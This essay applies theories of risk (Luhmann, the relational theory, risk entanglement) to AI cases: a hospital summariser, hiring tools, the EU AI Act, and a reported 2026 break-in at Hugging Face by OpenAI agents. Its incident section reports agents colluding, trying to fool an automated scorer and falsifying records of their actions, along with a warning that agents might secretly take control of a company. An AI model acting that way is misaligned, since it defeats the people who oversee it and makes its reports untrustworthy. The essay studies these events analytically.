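Suppose a hospital starts using a language model in March to summarise doctors' notes for nurses. For one rarely used drug, the model sometimes writes "milligrams" where the doctor wrote "micrograms", which multiplies the dose by a thousand. An engineer finds the flaw in June. By luck, no nurse has yet relied on a summary to give the drug.

Rosa's definition implies that patients were at risk from March, because their health was at stake and the outcome was uncertain. Aven and Renn's definition implies the same, since using the model was an activity with uncertain consequences for something people value. Slovic could say that there was a danger in March, but a risk only once people began to assess it. On Hansson's view, the factual part of the risk was there from the start, but judging how serious it was also requires values. If the relational theory is about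 what risk is, and it requires an observer at the time, it implies that patients faced no risk from this flaw until June. That seems plainly wrong, because a patient who learned about the flaw in July would have good reason to be angry about having been exposed to it in April.

The hospital might have tested the model and still missed the flaw. Say it checked 1,000 randomly chosen notes and found no serious errors. If the drug appears in one note in 5,000, the probability that the sample did not include it at all is

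(1 − 1/5,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.82

So there was about an 82% chance that the test could not have revealed the flaw, however carefully the staff read the summaries. A report of "no serious errors in 1,000 notes" would be true, but the nurses would learn almost nothing from it about this drug. Aven was concerned about the same gap between a risk and its description in the divers' case.

The staff may also have noticed the problem only in general terms. Many people who use a language model know that it can make mistakes, so someone at the hospital had probably thought in March that a bad summary could hurt a patient. Gottschalk-Mazouz distinguishes people who did not expect a thing to go wrong in that particular way from people who did not expect anything to go wrong at all. The relational theory doesn't specify how detailed a link has to be, so the hospital had identified a risk in March if a general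 worry is enough, but not if the link has to mention units of dose. The general worry also matters for blame, because it would have given the hospital a reason to look harder.

### A fear with no causal path

Suppose a patient at the same hospital fears that the program listens to conversations on the ward and passes them to her insurer. The program receives only typed notes. It runs on a computer with no microphone and no connection outside the hospital, and nobody sends its output to insurers.

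The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) has a similar example. Someone who doesn't know whether grass snakes are poisonous is uncertain whether one could poison her, but there is no risk of it, because they have no poison. The entry compares risk and uncertainty to truth and belief. By that standard, the patient is uncertain or mistaken, and the program poses no risk to the privacy of what she says on the ward. A realist like Rosa would presumably agree.

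The relational theory could go either way on whether she has identified a risk. She has a risk object, an object at risk and a story that connects them. That is enough if the story only has to be sincere, but not if the link has to respect causal knowledge, as the werewolf reply requires. The stricter reading gives the better answer, but the hospital would still need to understand her story to talk to her usefully. Telling her that the summaries are accurate would not help, because she needs to know that the computer can't hear her.

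The hospital could be wrong that there is no causal path, since that is a factual claim. If a contractor had connected the computer to the internet and plugged in a headset last week, her fear would be worth reconsidering. An engineer would settle the question by inspecting the machine, and the theory would not help with that inspection.

### Reading the theory as an account of identification

The objection is much weaker if the relational theory explains how people identify risks without saying what risks are. The theory then allows a risk to exist before anyone identifies it, so Boholm's remark about asbestos is consistent with the theory she published later. On this reading, the theory does describe beliefs about risk, as the objection alleges, but those beliefs can be true or false, and they determine what people do.

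The theory also helps explain why a risk goes unnoticed, since people may miss any of the risk's three parts. With asbestos, builders could see the dust and valued their health, but nobody had connected the two. At the hospital, staff cared about patients and knew that a wrong dose can kill, but they didn't know that the model changed the units. Medical research could expose the link between asbestos and cancer, and tests on rare drugs could expose the model's flaw.

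The facts also don't determine the risk object, so people have to choose it, as with the dangerous dog. Persson takes an example from Boholm and Ferreira about a home with a small child. Parents thinking about upbringing may treat the child as the risk object, while parents fitting a cooker guard and childproof sockets treat the home as the risk object. The probabilities and possible injuries could be the same in both cases. A realist can say that the child might get burned, but the parents can't tell from that fact alone whether to change the child's behaviour or the kitchen.

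On this reading, the theory no longer defines risk, so it needs a definition from elsewhere, such as Rosa's or Aven and Renn's. It also can't establish whether a link is true, how large a risk is or how many risks people have missed. If the engineer says the computer can't hear the ward and the patient says it can, the theory can describe both positions accurately but gives no reason to believe one over the other.

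## Those who decide and those who are affected

Suppose an engineer opens the hospital's computer, shows the patient that it has no microphone, and convinces her that it can't hear the ward. She and the hospital would still differ, because the hospital chose to use the program and she did not. If the program later fails in some other way, the hospital will have brought the trouble on itself, while she will suffer from other people's choice.

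The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann built a theory of risk on this difference. He calls a possible harm a risk for a party that attributes it to its own decision, and a danger for a party that attributes it to something outside itself, such as the weather or somebody else's decision. A faulty summary of the doctor's notes is therefore a risk for the hospital and a danger for the patient.

Slovic used "danger" for the real threat that people try to assess. Luhmann used it to describe where a party places the origin of a harm, regardless of how likely or severe the harm is. A leak at a chemical plant can be a risk to the owners and a danger to the neighbours even if both expect the same damage with the same probability.

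Whether a harm is attributed to a decision can change when people gain new options. *Unlocking Luhmann*, a glossary of his concepts, gives the example of rain. Getting wet was a danger until someone invented the umbrella. Now it can be a risk, because people can decide to leave their umbrella at home. Taking the umbrella isn't safe either, because they might lose it. Luhmann thought every decision carries some risk, so he contrasted risk with danger rather than with safety, which he considered an empty concept.

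People can also attribute a harm to a decision long after it was made. Kaufmann and Wichum (2016), in *Risk and Security*, mention CFCs, chemicals that manufacturers adopted for refrigerators and spray cans without imagining that they would thin the ozone layer. The thinning now looks like a consequence of that decision. Kaufmann and Wichum stress that Luhmann was observing how other people sort harms, and did not claim to sort them correctly himself.

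### What safety information can and can't change

A smoker may accept a high risk from cigarettes and still object to polluted air, even if she knows that smoking does more damage, because she chooses to smoke but other people decide how polluted the air is.

*Unlocking Luhmann* concludes from such cases that no rational argument can convince affected people that a danger is negligible. Residents near a planned power plant, for example, will not accept it however unlikely an accident is. In *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, Iguchi analyses the dispute over who was responsible for the accident, using Luhmann's idea of an "attribution conflict" between deciders and those they exclude.

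The conclusion is too strong as a prediction, since some residents welcome a power plant because they want the jobs or trust the operator. A narrower claim still holds: a safety report can change a resident's estimate of how likely an accident is, but it can't change who decided to build the plant. The report may reassure her if she is worried about the probability, but it doesn't address the objection that nobody asked her. It may even add to her worries, since a report that describes twelve unlikely ways for the plant to fail will probably include several she had never thought of.

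*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in insurance. A company uses an AI system to estimate customers' future illnesses and raises premiums accordingly. Independent agencies have certified the system, but a customer would probably still distrust it. Paaßen and colleagues think she could be justified, because the company earns more if the estimates are too high. That could be a good reason even if the company has never overcharged anyone. A certificate of accuracy shows how the system performed in testing, but the customer is worried about what the company has an incentive to do with it.

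Giving her a say in the decision would address her complaint more directly than another test. According to Kaufmann and Wichum, Luhmann later suggested temporary agreements between deciders and affected people that would not require either side to adopt the other's view. For instance, a plant operator might agree to shut down whenever a monitor at the village school reads above a certain level. The residents could accept that and still regard the plant as a danger.

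### Trust and the origin of the harm

Under Boholm and Corvellec's theory, the farmers at Hallandsås faced a risk even though it was the railway that chose to dig the tunnel. Christoffersen's *Risk, Danger, and Trust* (2018) proposes three refinements to the theory. The first separates dangers from risks. Under Luhmann's definitions, the tunnel was a risk to the railway and a danger to the farmers. Christoffersen therefore renames the theory a "Relational Theory of Risk and Danger".

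Another refinement is that people want to exclude a threatening object only if they choose to distrust it. For AI, this choice is rarely all or nothing. Paaßen and colleagues point out that people can trust and distrust the same system at once, and that this is sensible if they trust it with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it with others. But only some people can act on their distrust. A hospital can stop using software it distrusts, whereas a patient can usually only complain.

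Christoffersen's remaining refinement distinguishes harms that originate in the injured party from those that originate in the outside world. This helps with conflicts in which the parties agree on everything in the original theory. Suppose the owner of a small shop asks a chatbot when her tax return is due, gets the wrong date and has to pay a fine. She and the developer agree that the wrong answer was the risk object, that her money was the object at risk, and that she lost it by relying on the answer. They can still disagree about where the harm began. The developer points to a notice under the chat window telling users to check important facts, and argues that the harm began with her carelessness. She replies that it began with the product, which gave a precise date with no sign of doubt.

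The remedy depends on where the harm starts. If it starts with users, the developer might offer training or a larger warning, but if it starts with the product, the developer should make the chatbot look up the date or decline to give one.

Paaßen and colleagues cite research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automatic systems, for example under time pressure. Both sides could use this research. It shows that part of the problem lies with the user, but also that over-reliance is predictable, and a developer who can predict a mistake has some responsibility to design for it. The developer's case is even weaker if its advertisements encouraged people to ask the chatbot about tax.

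Trust complicates Luhmann's distinction. Someone who trusts another party risks misplacing that trust, and to that extent becomes a decision-maker. By persuading the shopkeeper to trust its chatbot, the developer also made it easier to attribute her loss to her own decision.

### Decision-makers, beneficiaries and people exposed

Luhmann's distinction does not treat the people who benefit as a separate group, but the ethics of risk does. In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) take three roles from Hansson's work: the decision-maker, the beneficiary and the person exposed to the risk. They define an ethical risk as the possibility that one party connected with an AI system will fail in its ethical responsibilities towards another, and the roles help to show which responsibilities each party has towards the others.

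One person can hold all three roles, like a climber who goes up a cliff alone for fun. When several parties share them, Douglas and colleagues use a classification by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff:

- In a paternalist relationship, one party decides, and another both benefits and is exposed. The developer of a self-driving taxi has this relationship with its passengers.
- In a guarantor relationship, the decision-maker carries the risk and someone else benefits. Microsoft, for instance, promised to pay users' legal costs if what they made with certain of its AI tools turned out to infringe copyright.
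- In a negative externality, the decision-maker benefits and someone else is exposed. This is the most worrying arrangement, because a party that gains from a risk without bearing it has less reason to be careful.
- In an adjudicatory relationship, a party such as a regulator decides how benefits and risks fall on others.

In hiring, for example, a developer builds a program that scores job applications, an employer uses it to choose whom to interview, and the program might reject someone who would have been good at the job.

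| Party | What it decides | What it could gain | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data and what the score measures | Sales | Customers and reputation |
| Employer | Whether to use the tool and what score is high enough | Recruiters' time | A good employee, or a discrimination case |
| Applicant | Whether to apply | A quicker answer, and perhaps a fairer reading | The job and equal treatment |

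Each of the three holds every role to some extent, so the labels "decision-maker" for the employer and "person exposed" for the applicant are too simple. How much each has at stake depends on the circumstances. Suppose 5,000 people apply for 50 jobs, 500 of them are well qualified, and the tool wrongly rejects 20 of those. The employer can still choose from 480 good candidates and may never notice the error, while each of the 20 has lost any chance of the job. Their loss is close to a negative externality. But if only three people in the country can do the job and the tool rejects one, the employer also has a good deal to lose.

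The roles can also change without the software changing. Suppose the developer promises to pay the employer's costs in any discrimination case. The developer is now the guarantor, and the employer has less reason to check the scores for bias, but the applicants are no better protected.

The employer might instead offer applicants a box to tick if they want a person to read their application. The box works like Luhmann's umbrella. An applicant who leaves it blank has formally chosen the machine, so the employer can attribute a wrongful rejection to her decision. But if applicants suspect that ticking the box counts against them, the employer has made them responsible for the outcome without giving them much control over it.

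### Domination

Douglas and colleagues call this kind of problem "domination", a term from republican political theory, which understands freedom as the absence of arbitrary power over a person. They follow Lovett in defining power as arbitrary to the extent that no effective and commonly known rules, procedures or goals constrain how its holder could use it.

Maheshwari and Nyholm, whom Douglas and colleagues follow, apply the idea of domination to risk. A decision-maker dominates the people it exposes to a risk if they depend on it, it has more power than they do, and they can't limit or control its ability to expose them. Passengers in a self-driving taxi depend on its developer, but Douglas and colleagues don't consider them dominated, because they chose to get in and the developer is accountable to them. Pedestrians and other drivers didn't choose to share the road with the taxi, and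 they can't stop the developer from operating there except by campaigning for a ban. Apart from the limits set by traffic law, the developer's decisions are arbitrary from their point of view.

A job applicant who can choose among ten similar employers depends little on any one of them, but much more on the developer of a hiring tool that all ten use. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) notes that an automated system applies the same decision rules to everyone it affects, whereas a single human decision-maker can affect only a limited number of people. One recruiter's odd prejudice might keep the applicant from one job, but the same prejudice in the shared tool could keep her from all ten.

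Being in danger is different from being dominated. A pedestrian in a city with strict, well-enforced rules for self-driving taxis is still in danger from them in Luhmann's sense, because someone else decides to run them, but the taxi company's power over her is no longer arbitrary. Conversely, a worker who agrees to let software monitor her because she would otherwise lose her job could still be dominated, even though she made a decision and her manager may call the consequences a risk she accepted.

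Douglas and colleagues argue that decision-makers' ethical responsibilities help to prevent domination. Developers should reduce the risks they impose, explain their decisions and accept blame when they deserve it. These responsibilities seem to help prevent domination only if somebody can enforce them. Lovett's definition concerns how a party could use its power, so an employer who treats applicants fairly out of kindness but could stop without consequences still has arbitrary power over them. Applicants would need effective rules to protect them, and for AI in Europe the obvious candidate is the AI Act.

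### Fundamental rights in the AI Act

In 2024, the sociologist Isabel Kusche used Luhmann's theory to examine how the Act distinguishes harms from other effects of AI. Kusche closely read the text agreed by the EU institutions, along with the European Commission's draft of April 2021, the Council's revision of December 2022, Parliament's version of June 2023 and a leaked table comparing them. Kusche also analysed the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI and the 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act draws. The study examined the concept of risk in these texts and did not offer a legal interpretation of their wording.

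Earlier regulation of technologies such as nuclear power dealt mainly with threats to health, safety and the environment. The AI Act adds threats to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. For example, it classes hiring tools as high-risk, although they rarely injure anyone. Kusche found that the Act treats fundamental rights both as the standard AI systems have to meet and as something those systems might damage.

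Kusche argues that this causes legal problems because fundamental rights are general principles that don't specify in advance which actions are forbidden. Governments may restrict these rights if the restriction is proportionate and no milder measure would work. Courts decide case by case whether someone has violated a right. An employer who wants to know whether a scoring tool harms applicants' right to privacy therefore can't settle the question just by comparing the tool with the right.

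The same problem affects the list of high-risk uses. With nuclear power, experts could at least try to estimate the chance of an accident before politicians decided whether to accept it, although the two steps were never fully separate. Under the Act, the things at risk are political values, so deciding how serious a risk is means deciding how much those values matter. Kusche finds every item on the list plausible but can find no rule for how the items were chosen. The Commission may add a use if its risk is at least equivalent to that of uses already on the list, but Kusche sees no method for deciding whether risks are equivalent. In practice, the bodies that write technical standards will make much of this judgement, although they have no experience with fundamental rights.

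*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) similarly criticizes these models for assuming certain risks without acknowledging how someone decided on them and whom that person considered. Under the relational theory, the same question applies to any list of risks.

Kusche's last argument is that the Act is unlikely to achieve its aim of creating the conditions for trustworthy AI. The Act is supposed to encourage people to use trustworthy AI, and the ethics guidelines treat respect for fundamental rights as the basis of trustworthiness. But people need a reason to trust these systems because the systems might violate their rights. The Act also provides for cases in which a high-risk system meets all its requirements and still presents a risk. And most high-risk uses involve someone with little choice. An employee whose manager uses AI to evaluate her will be evaluated whether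 or not she trusts the system. In Luhmann's terms she faces a danger, and she may not even notice the harm if it consists of an unfairly low score.

### How well the criticism holds up

A standard can itself be at risk without contradiction. Burglars, for example, threaten the same property rights that courts use to judge them. Kusche concedes that the legal paradox looks weaker once one distinguishes general principles from the specific laws that protect them. The Commission also has some guidance on what to add to the high-risk list. The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires it to consider, among other factors, whether affected people can realistically opt out and whether they are in a weaker position than the party using the system. These factors come close to the conditions for domination, though the Act doesn't specify how to weigh them against one another.

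Douglas and colleagues' account suggests a better reply, which is that rules can reduce arbitrary power even if nobody can calculate the risk they address. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document them, test their data, keep automatic records and make human oversight possible. An employer bound by such rules has less freedom to reject applicants arbitrarily, whether or not they trust the tool. So even if Kusche is right that the Act won't make AI trustworthy, the Act could still be worth having for people who can't avoid AI.

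This reply holds only if the rules work. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation* warns that affected people may struggle to detect, prove and contest discrimination by automated systems, partly because they can't easily compare their treatment with other people's. A rejected applicant, for example, usually doesn't know what scores others received. Kusche adds that the authorities who are supposed to check high-risk systems depend mainly on information from the providers.

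The amendments of July 2026 leave most of Kusche's argument in place. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that they don't overhaul the Act's structure or its risk-based approach. But they weaken the reply for now, because they delay the obligations for high-risk systems, including those used in employment. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for hiring tools and the other uses on the list. Until then, applicants have to rely on older protections such as discrimination and data protection law.

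From 2 December 2026, the same amendments prohibit AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, defended the changes as a way to act against AI that compromises "fundamental rights or human dignity", as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports. Legislators made a political judgement about which harms mattered, as Kusche would expect. But they turned a general value into a rule that a company can follow without first weighing one right against another. Doing this for hiring is harder, because employers have to reject most applicants and the law has to distinguish fair rejections from unfair ones.

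The amendments also widen the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). To check whether its tool rejects more applicants from one ethnic group, a developer needs data on ethnicity. The developer would decide whether to run the check, while applicants could benefit from fairer scores but would also risk having their data misused or leaked.

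## How one party's response becomes another party's risk

Checking a hiring tool for bias is a precaution, but it can give applicants something new to fear. Von Scheve and Lange's 2023 extension of the relational theory covers cases like this, where one party's way of handling a risk affects someone else.

The 2011 theory relates two ideas in an observer's mind, the risk object and the object at risk. Von Scheve and Lange keep this relation and add relations between actors, who may be people, organisations or whole sectors such as finance. They argue that ideas about risk lead to "risk practices", the often habitual ways people act on risks and try to reduce them. These practices affect other people and so create social relations that von Scheve and Lange call independent of any observer.

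Suppose a city closes its theatres to slow the spread of a virus. A theatre owner loses her ticket sales even if she thinks the virus is harmless. The closure has changed her relation to the city, whether or not she shares its view of the risk.

"Independent of any observer" slightly overstates this, because the relation depends on what at least one party believed. The city would have left the theatres open if its officials hadn't considered the virus a threat. But once that party has acted, the effects on others don't depend on what those others believe.

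Von Scheve and Lange also claim that the engineers and farmers at Hallandsås became socially related only through their ideas about risk. That seems wrong. The digging would have lowered the farmers' groundwater even if nobody had noticed, and a railway builder normally has to deal with local landowners before digging. The ideas about risk are more useful for explaining how the two groups treated each other afterwards.

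### Entanglement and reciprocity

Risk entanglement occurs when actors become related through what each treats as a risk object and an object at risk. Risk reciprocity is the special case in which two actors each treat the other as a risk object.

Von Scheve and Lange use Covid-19 to show how entanglement can turn into reciprocity. At first, politicians and businesses both regarded the virus as the risk object, though politicians wanted to protect social order and businesses wanted to protect their revenue. They were already entangled, because a lockdown could ruin a business and mass layoffs could cause trouble for a government, but neither had to regard the other as the threat. Then governments imposed restrictions, and some businesses tried to evade them to make a profit or survive. A restaurant owner might now fear the next government order more than the virus, while a minister might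 fear that restaurants would undermine the rules.

At Hallandsås, the entanglement began with the tunnel, which the engineers wanted to protect and the farmers feared. Von Scheve and Lange describe a hypothetical sequence of events from there. Further work on the tunnel or the rock around it might lower the groundwater again, and the farmers would start to fear the engineers' work as well as the tunnel. The farmers might then protest and demand expensive reinforcement, and the railway would start to fear the farmers.

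This can count as reciprocity even if the two sides face unequal risks. A protest might cost the railway a small part of its budget, while a family might lose its farm if its well runs dry.

Von Scheve and Lange compare reciprocity to the sociologist Talcott Parsons's "double contingency", in which each side's conduct depends on what it expects the other to do. For example, if a ministry expects restaurants to cheat, it may write stricter rules, and if owners expect stricter rules, they have more reason to hide what they do. Each side's behaviour then confirms the other's fear, so the conflict can escalate even if neither side wanted one.

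The paper defines entanglement in two ways. According to the abstract, entanglement arises when at least two actors share a risk object but have different objects at risk. Covid-19 fits this definition, but the tunnel doesn't, because only the farmers saw it as a risk object. The definition in the body of the paper covers both cases, because it requires only that actors become related through their ideas of risk objects and objects at risk. This wider definition is better to use because von Scheve and Lange introduce the concept with the tunnel example.

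The abstract's version is also too broad. During the pandemic, a baker in Lisbon may have feared for her shop and a teacher in Osaka for his students' health. They had a common risk object and different objects at risk, but it would be odd to call them entangled. The abstract omits a requirement that appears in von Scheve and Lange's explanation of the Covid-19 case, where politicians and businesses were entangled because decisions that one side made to avoid harm could endanger the other. To establish entanglement, then, one should be able to identify something that one party does about a risk and explain how it could harm the other.

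### Banks and the German state

Von Scheve and Lange developed these concepts in a study of German finance and politics between 2017 and 2020. They conducted 68 interviews, 25 of them with people at banks and insurance companies and 26 with people in politics and government, mostly members of the finance and budget committees of the federal and state parliaments. The other 17 were with people in the state executive, such as financial supervisors, central bank staff and treasury officials who issue government bonds. For a year, the researchers also observed public and closed meetings of the finance committee of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament.

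German supervisors leave banks to manage their own risks. One supervisor told the researchers that taking risks is the bank's job, and that the authority only checks that the bank manages them reasonably. Big banks with large risks get closer scrutiny than small, safe ones. Much of the authority's influence comes from what banks expect it to do. Another interviewee compared the authority to a forester, because people take their rubbish home when they see him in the distance.

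The bankers mostly agreed that stricter regulation had made the financial sector more stable. They still regarded the regulator as a risk object, because it could intervene in their business and reduce their profits, and because they couldn't be sure which methods it would accept. A risk manager at a savings bank complained that the regulator told banks to work out their own approach and then objected to the result. He thought his department should really do all its work twice, once in the way the regulator wanted and once in a way that helped the bank control its risks.

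Regulators feared that banks would evade the rules. Their object at risk was successful supervision, and with it the state's power to enforce its decisions. One supervisor admitted that in such a complex field somebody always slips through.

Politicians had a harder problem, because they wanted to restrain the banks but also needed them. If banks collapsed, the public could lose a great deal of money and politicians could lose their seats. One member of the Bundestag committee said the party group's ultimate interest was making sure that taxpayers would not have to pay again. But the state also relies on banks to buy its bonds, lend to companies and support pensions, so rules that were too strict could do harm too, and could drive banks into less regulated markets. Another member of parliament compared regulation to firing a shotgun into fog and finding out later whether you had hit the right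 person.

The bankers feared that politicians would regulate too much and cut into their profits. One banker acknowledged that the state had saved the financial system in the crisis of 2007 to 2009, but argued that states now needed the banks more than the banks needed them.

Lange and von Scheve (2022), in *Risk Entanglement in the Finance-State Nexus*, drew on the same interviews and found that state officials described the threat as "systemic risk", the danger that the whole financial system could fail, while bankers described it as "political risk", the danger from the state. The head of one bank's derivatives department called political risk a completely new category. In the past, it had meant wondering which of Germany's two main parties would win an election, and the answer had never changed much. With Brexit, the bank had no statistical record of countries leaving the European Union,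 so its staff had to classify the risks in words instead of calculating them.

People within the state also disagreed about systemic risk. In committee meetings, members of parliament tended to discuss it as if it were either present or absent. An analyst whose job was to estimate it thought this made no sense, because the risk lies on a continuum with no single threshold where it starts. A bank that worries about "the state" may therefore be worrying about several groups that disagree with one another.

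Lange and von Scheve suggest that each side's fears could increase the other's. For instance, a new rule might lead many banks to sell the same kind of bond at once, causing its price to fall. Alarmed, the government would write another rule, and the banks would have one more political risk to protect themselves from. They propose this cycle as a subject for future research, and their interviews don't demonstrate it.

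Bankers and officials described each other as threats and explained what they did about it, which is good evidence that risk reciprocity exists in German finance and shows how the people involved understand it. The study can't show how common reciprocity is, because the researchers picked interviewees to cover a wide range of jobs, not to represent the sector. They also chose a field in which the two sides had long depended on each other and had just come through two crises. Bakeries and food inspectors might fear each other much less. The researchers relied largely on what people said about their own conduct, although the year of committee meetings gave them some check on the politicians. Because both papers use the same 68 interviews, the 2022 paper does not independently confirm the 2023 one.

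### Four accounts of one break-in

Von Scheve and Lange did not write about AI, so the two cases that follow are a new application of their concepts.

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and had meant to keep the agents off the internet.

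Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible for the break-in. It described the threat as an autonomous AI attacker. The company was worried about its internal data and passwords, its customers' and partners' data, and the models and software that users download from it. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models or software.

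Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the break-in. It called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said it was publishing early findings to help "defenders", who protect computer systems. By 26 August, its emphasis had changed. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the break-in as a "warning shot" about agents that take dangerous actions no human directed. The object at risk had grown from computer systems to human control over AI. OpenAI also acknowledged its own failures. It had not run its usual monitoring on these tests, and one of its teams had noticed early signs of trouble in May.

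METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from another research organisation to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work so that they could fool it. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

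For METR, then, the records were an object at risk. Investigators who can't trust an agent's records will struggle to find out what it did. In an October 2026 post, METR argued that tools for observing agents should count as security-critical infrastructure. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, went further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, warning that future agents might hide inside an AI company and gradually take control of it.

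The state of California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats the company as the risk object. The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that its culture puts growth ahead of safety. The state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It wants to protect the public and any computer connected to the internet, and argues that people should not have to pay to defend themselves against a company's experiments. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

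| Party | Risk object | Object at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | An autonomous AI attacker | Its own data and passwords, and its users' data, models and software |
| OpenAI | Capable agents without adequate safeguards | Computer systems and, by August, human control over AI |
| METR | Agents that collude and falsify records | Reliable tests and records of what agents do |
| California Attorney General | OpenAI's testing decisions and culture | The public, connected computers and the money people spend protecting them |

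The accounts point to different remedies. If the problem is that agents lacked safeguards, OpenAI can add them, and it started doing so. It also paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. But its promises are less reassuring if the problem is a culture that neglects safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California is asking the court to order changes, penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

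A reassuring statement can also be less informative than it sounds, depending on which object at risk it covers. OpenAI wrote that the events did not affect OpenAI customer data. Xinhua reports that Hugging Face's investigation found the agents had accessed five datasets belonging to Hugging Face customers. Both statements can be true because they concern different companies' customers.

Some of the disagreement, however, is about who notified whom, which is a question of fact and doesn't depend on what each party values. OpenAI wrote in August that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, that the next day it traced the activity to the break-in, and that it then notified Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

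The four accounts also do not reflect equally free choices about what to worry about. METR's agreement with OpenAI left the company's own investigation and its plans for fixing the problem out of scope, which largely excluded the risk object that California later named. METR's report therefore gives no reason to think that OpenAI's management was sound or unsound.

### Who became a risk to whom

OpenAI ran the test as a precaution, to learn how dangerous its models were and choose suitable safeguards. It had removed some protections to measure the models' full ability. This precaution led to the attack on Hugging Face. The two companies were therefore entangled in the demanding sense, because OpenAI's response to one risk harmed Hugging Face. In Luhmann's terms, the test was a risk for OpenAI and a danger for Hugging Face.

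The risk doesn't appear to have become reciprocal. The companies investigated the break-in together, and OpenAI's account contains no sign that it saw Hugging Face as a threat. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, though he added that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. He also asked for the details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. These requests suggest that he regarded secrecy as a risk object, but they don't make Hugging Face a risk object for OpenAI.

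Other companies' precautions also hindered Hugging Face. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters, which were meant to stop hackers, blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from somebody planning one. Hugging Face used a freely downloadable model on its own computers instead. It said it was not arguing against safety measures.

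The providers and Hugging Face both wanted to stop attacks, and nobody gained from the blocked requests, so "conflict of interest" would be a poor description of this. Someone looking for opposed interests might conclude that there was nothing to fix. Looking for entanglement would mean asking what the precaution does to other people, and might suggest an exemption for defenders whom the provider has vetted. OpenAI has a programme of this kind and added Hugging Face to it after the break-in.

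OpenAI and METR came closer to reciprocity. METR wrote in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It admitted that these concerns affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its substantive conclusions. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR's private version included more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, to protect its intellectual property.

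METR had reason to fear that OpenAI and other companies would shut investigators out, and OpenAI had reason to fear that METR would publish its secrets. But neither treated the other simply as a threat. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more than a thousand unredacted records. The report doesn't seem to have ended their cooperation. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which two researchers looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

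The term "conflict of interest" does fit here in its ordinary sense, since someone who should judge impartially has a reason not to. The usual remedy is to disclose payments or forbid them. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments. A rule about fees would not have addressed most of the pressure METR described, which came from wanting companies to grant it access in the future.

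The risk is reciprocal, because a developer that fears what investigators will publish may invite fewer of them or offer them stricter terms. METR wants future investigators to have broad access, including the ability to search training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That would probably make developers more worried about their secrets. A law that gave investigators access after a serious incident would ease METR's worry, because METR would no longer need an invitation, but the developer's worry would remain unless the law also protected trade secrets.

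The concept of reciprocity adds little to the case of California and OpenAI, because the state plainly treats OpenAI as a risk object and almost any defendant would see a lawsuit as a threat. Less obviously, lawsuits could make developers more secretive. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state's investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If developers expect a lawsuit each time they disclose an incident, they may disclose fewer, and the state would then know less and have more to fear. This would resemble the circle that Lange and von Scheve suggested for banks. However, developers may disclose more if they expect courts to punish concealment.

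### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department relied on export controls, which are legal limits on giving sensitive technology to foreigners (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The order cited national security and applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to be sure of complying (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

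Anthropic later explained that the government issued the order because it had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls about three weeks after imposing them.

This was clearly entanglement. The government acted to protect national security, and Anthropic lost the use of its best products as a result. Anthropic then protected itself by also shutting off American customers, whom the order did not cover. A firm in Ohio that had built its customer service on Fable 5 would have lost the model because Anthropic responded to the government's precaution with one of its own.

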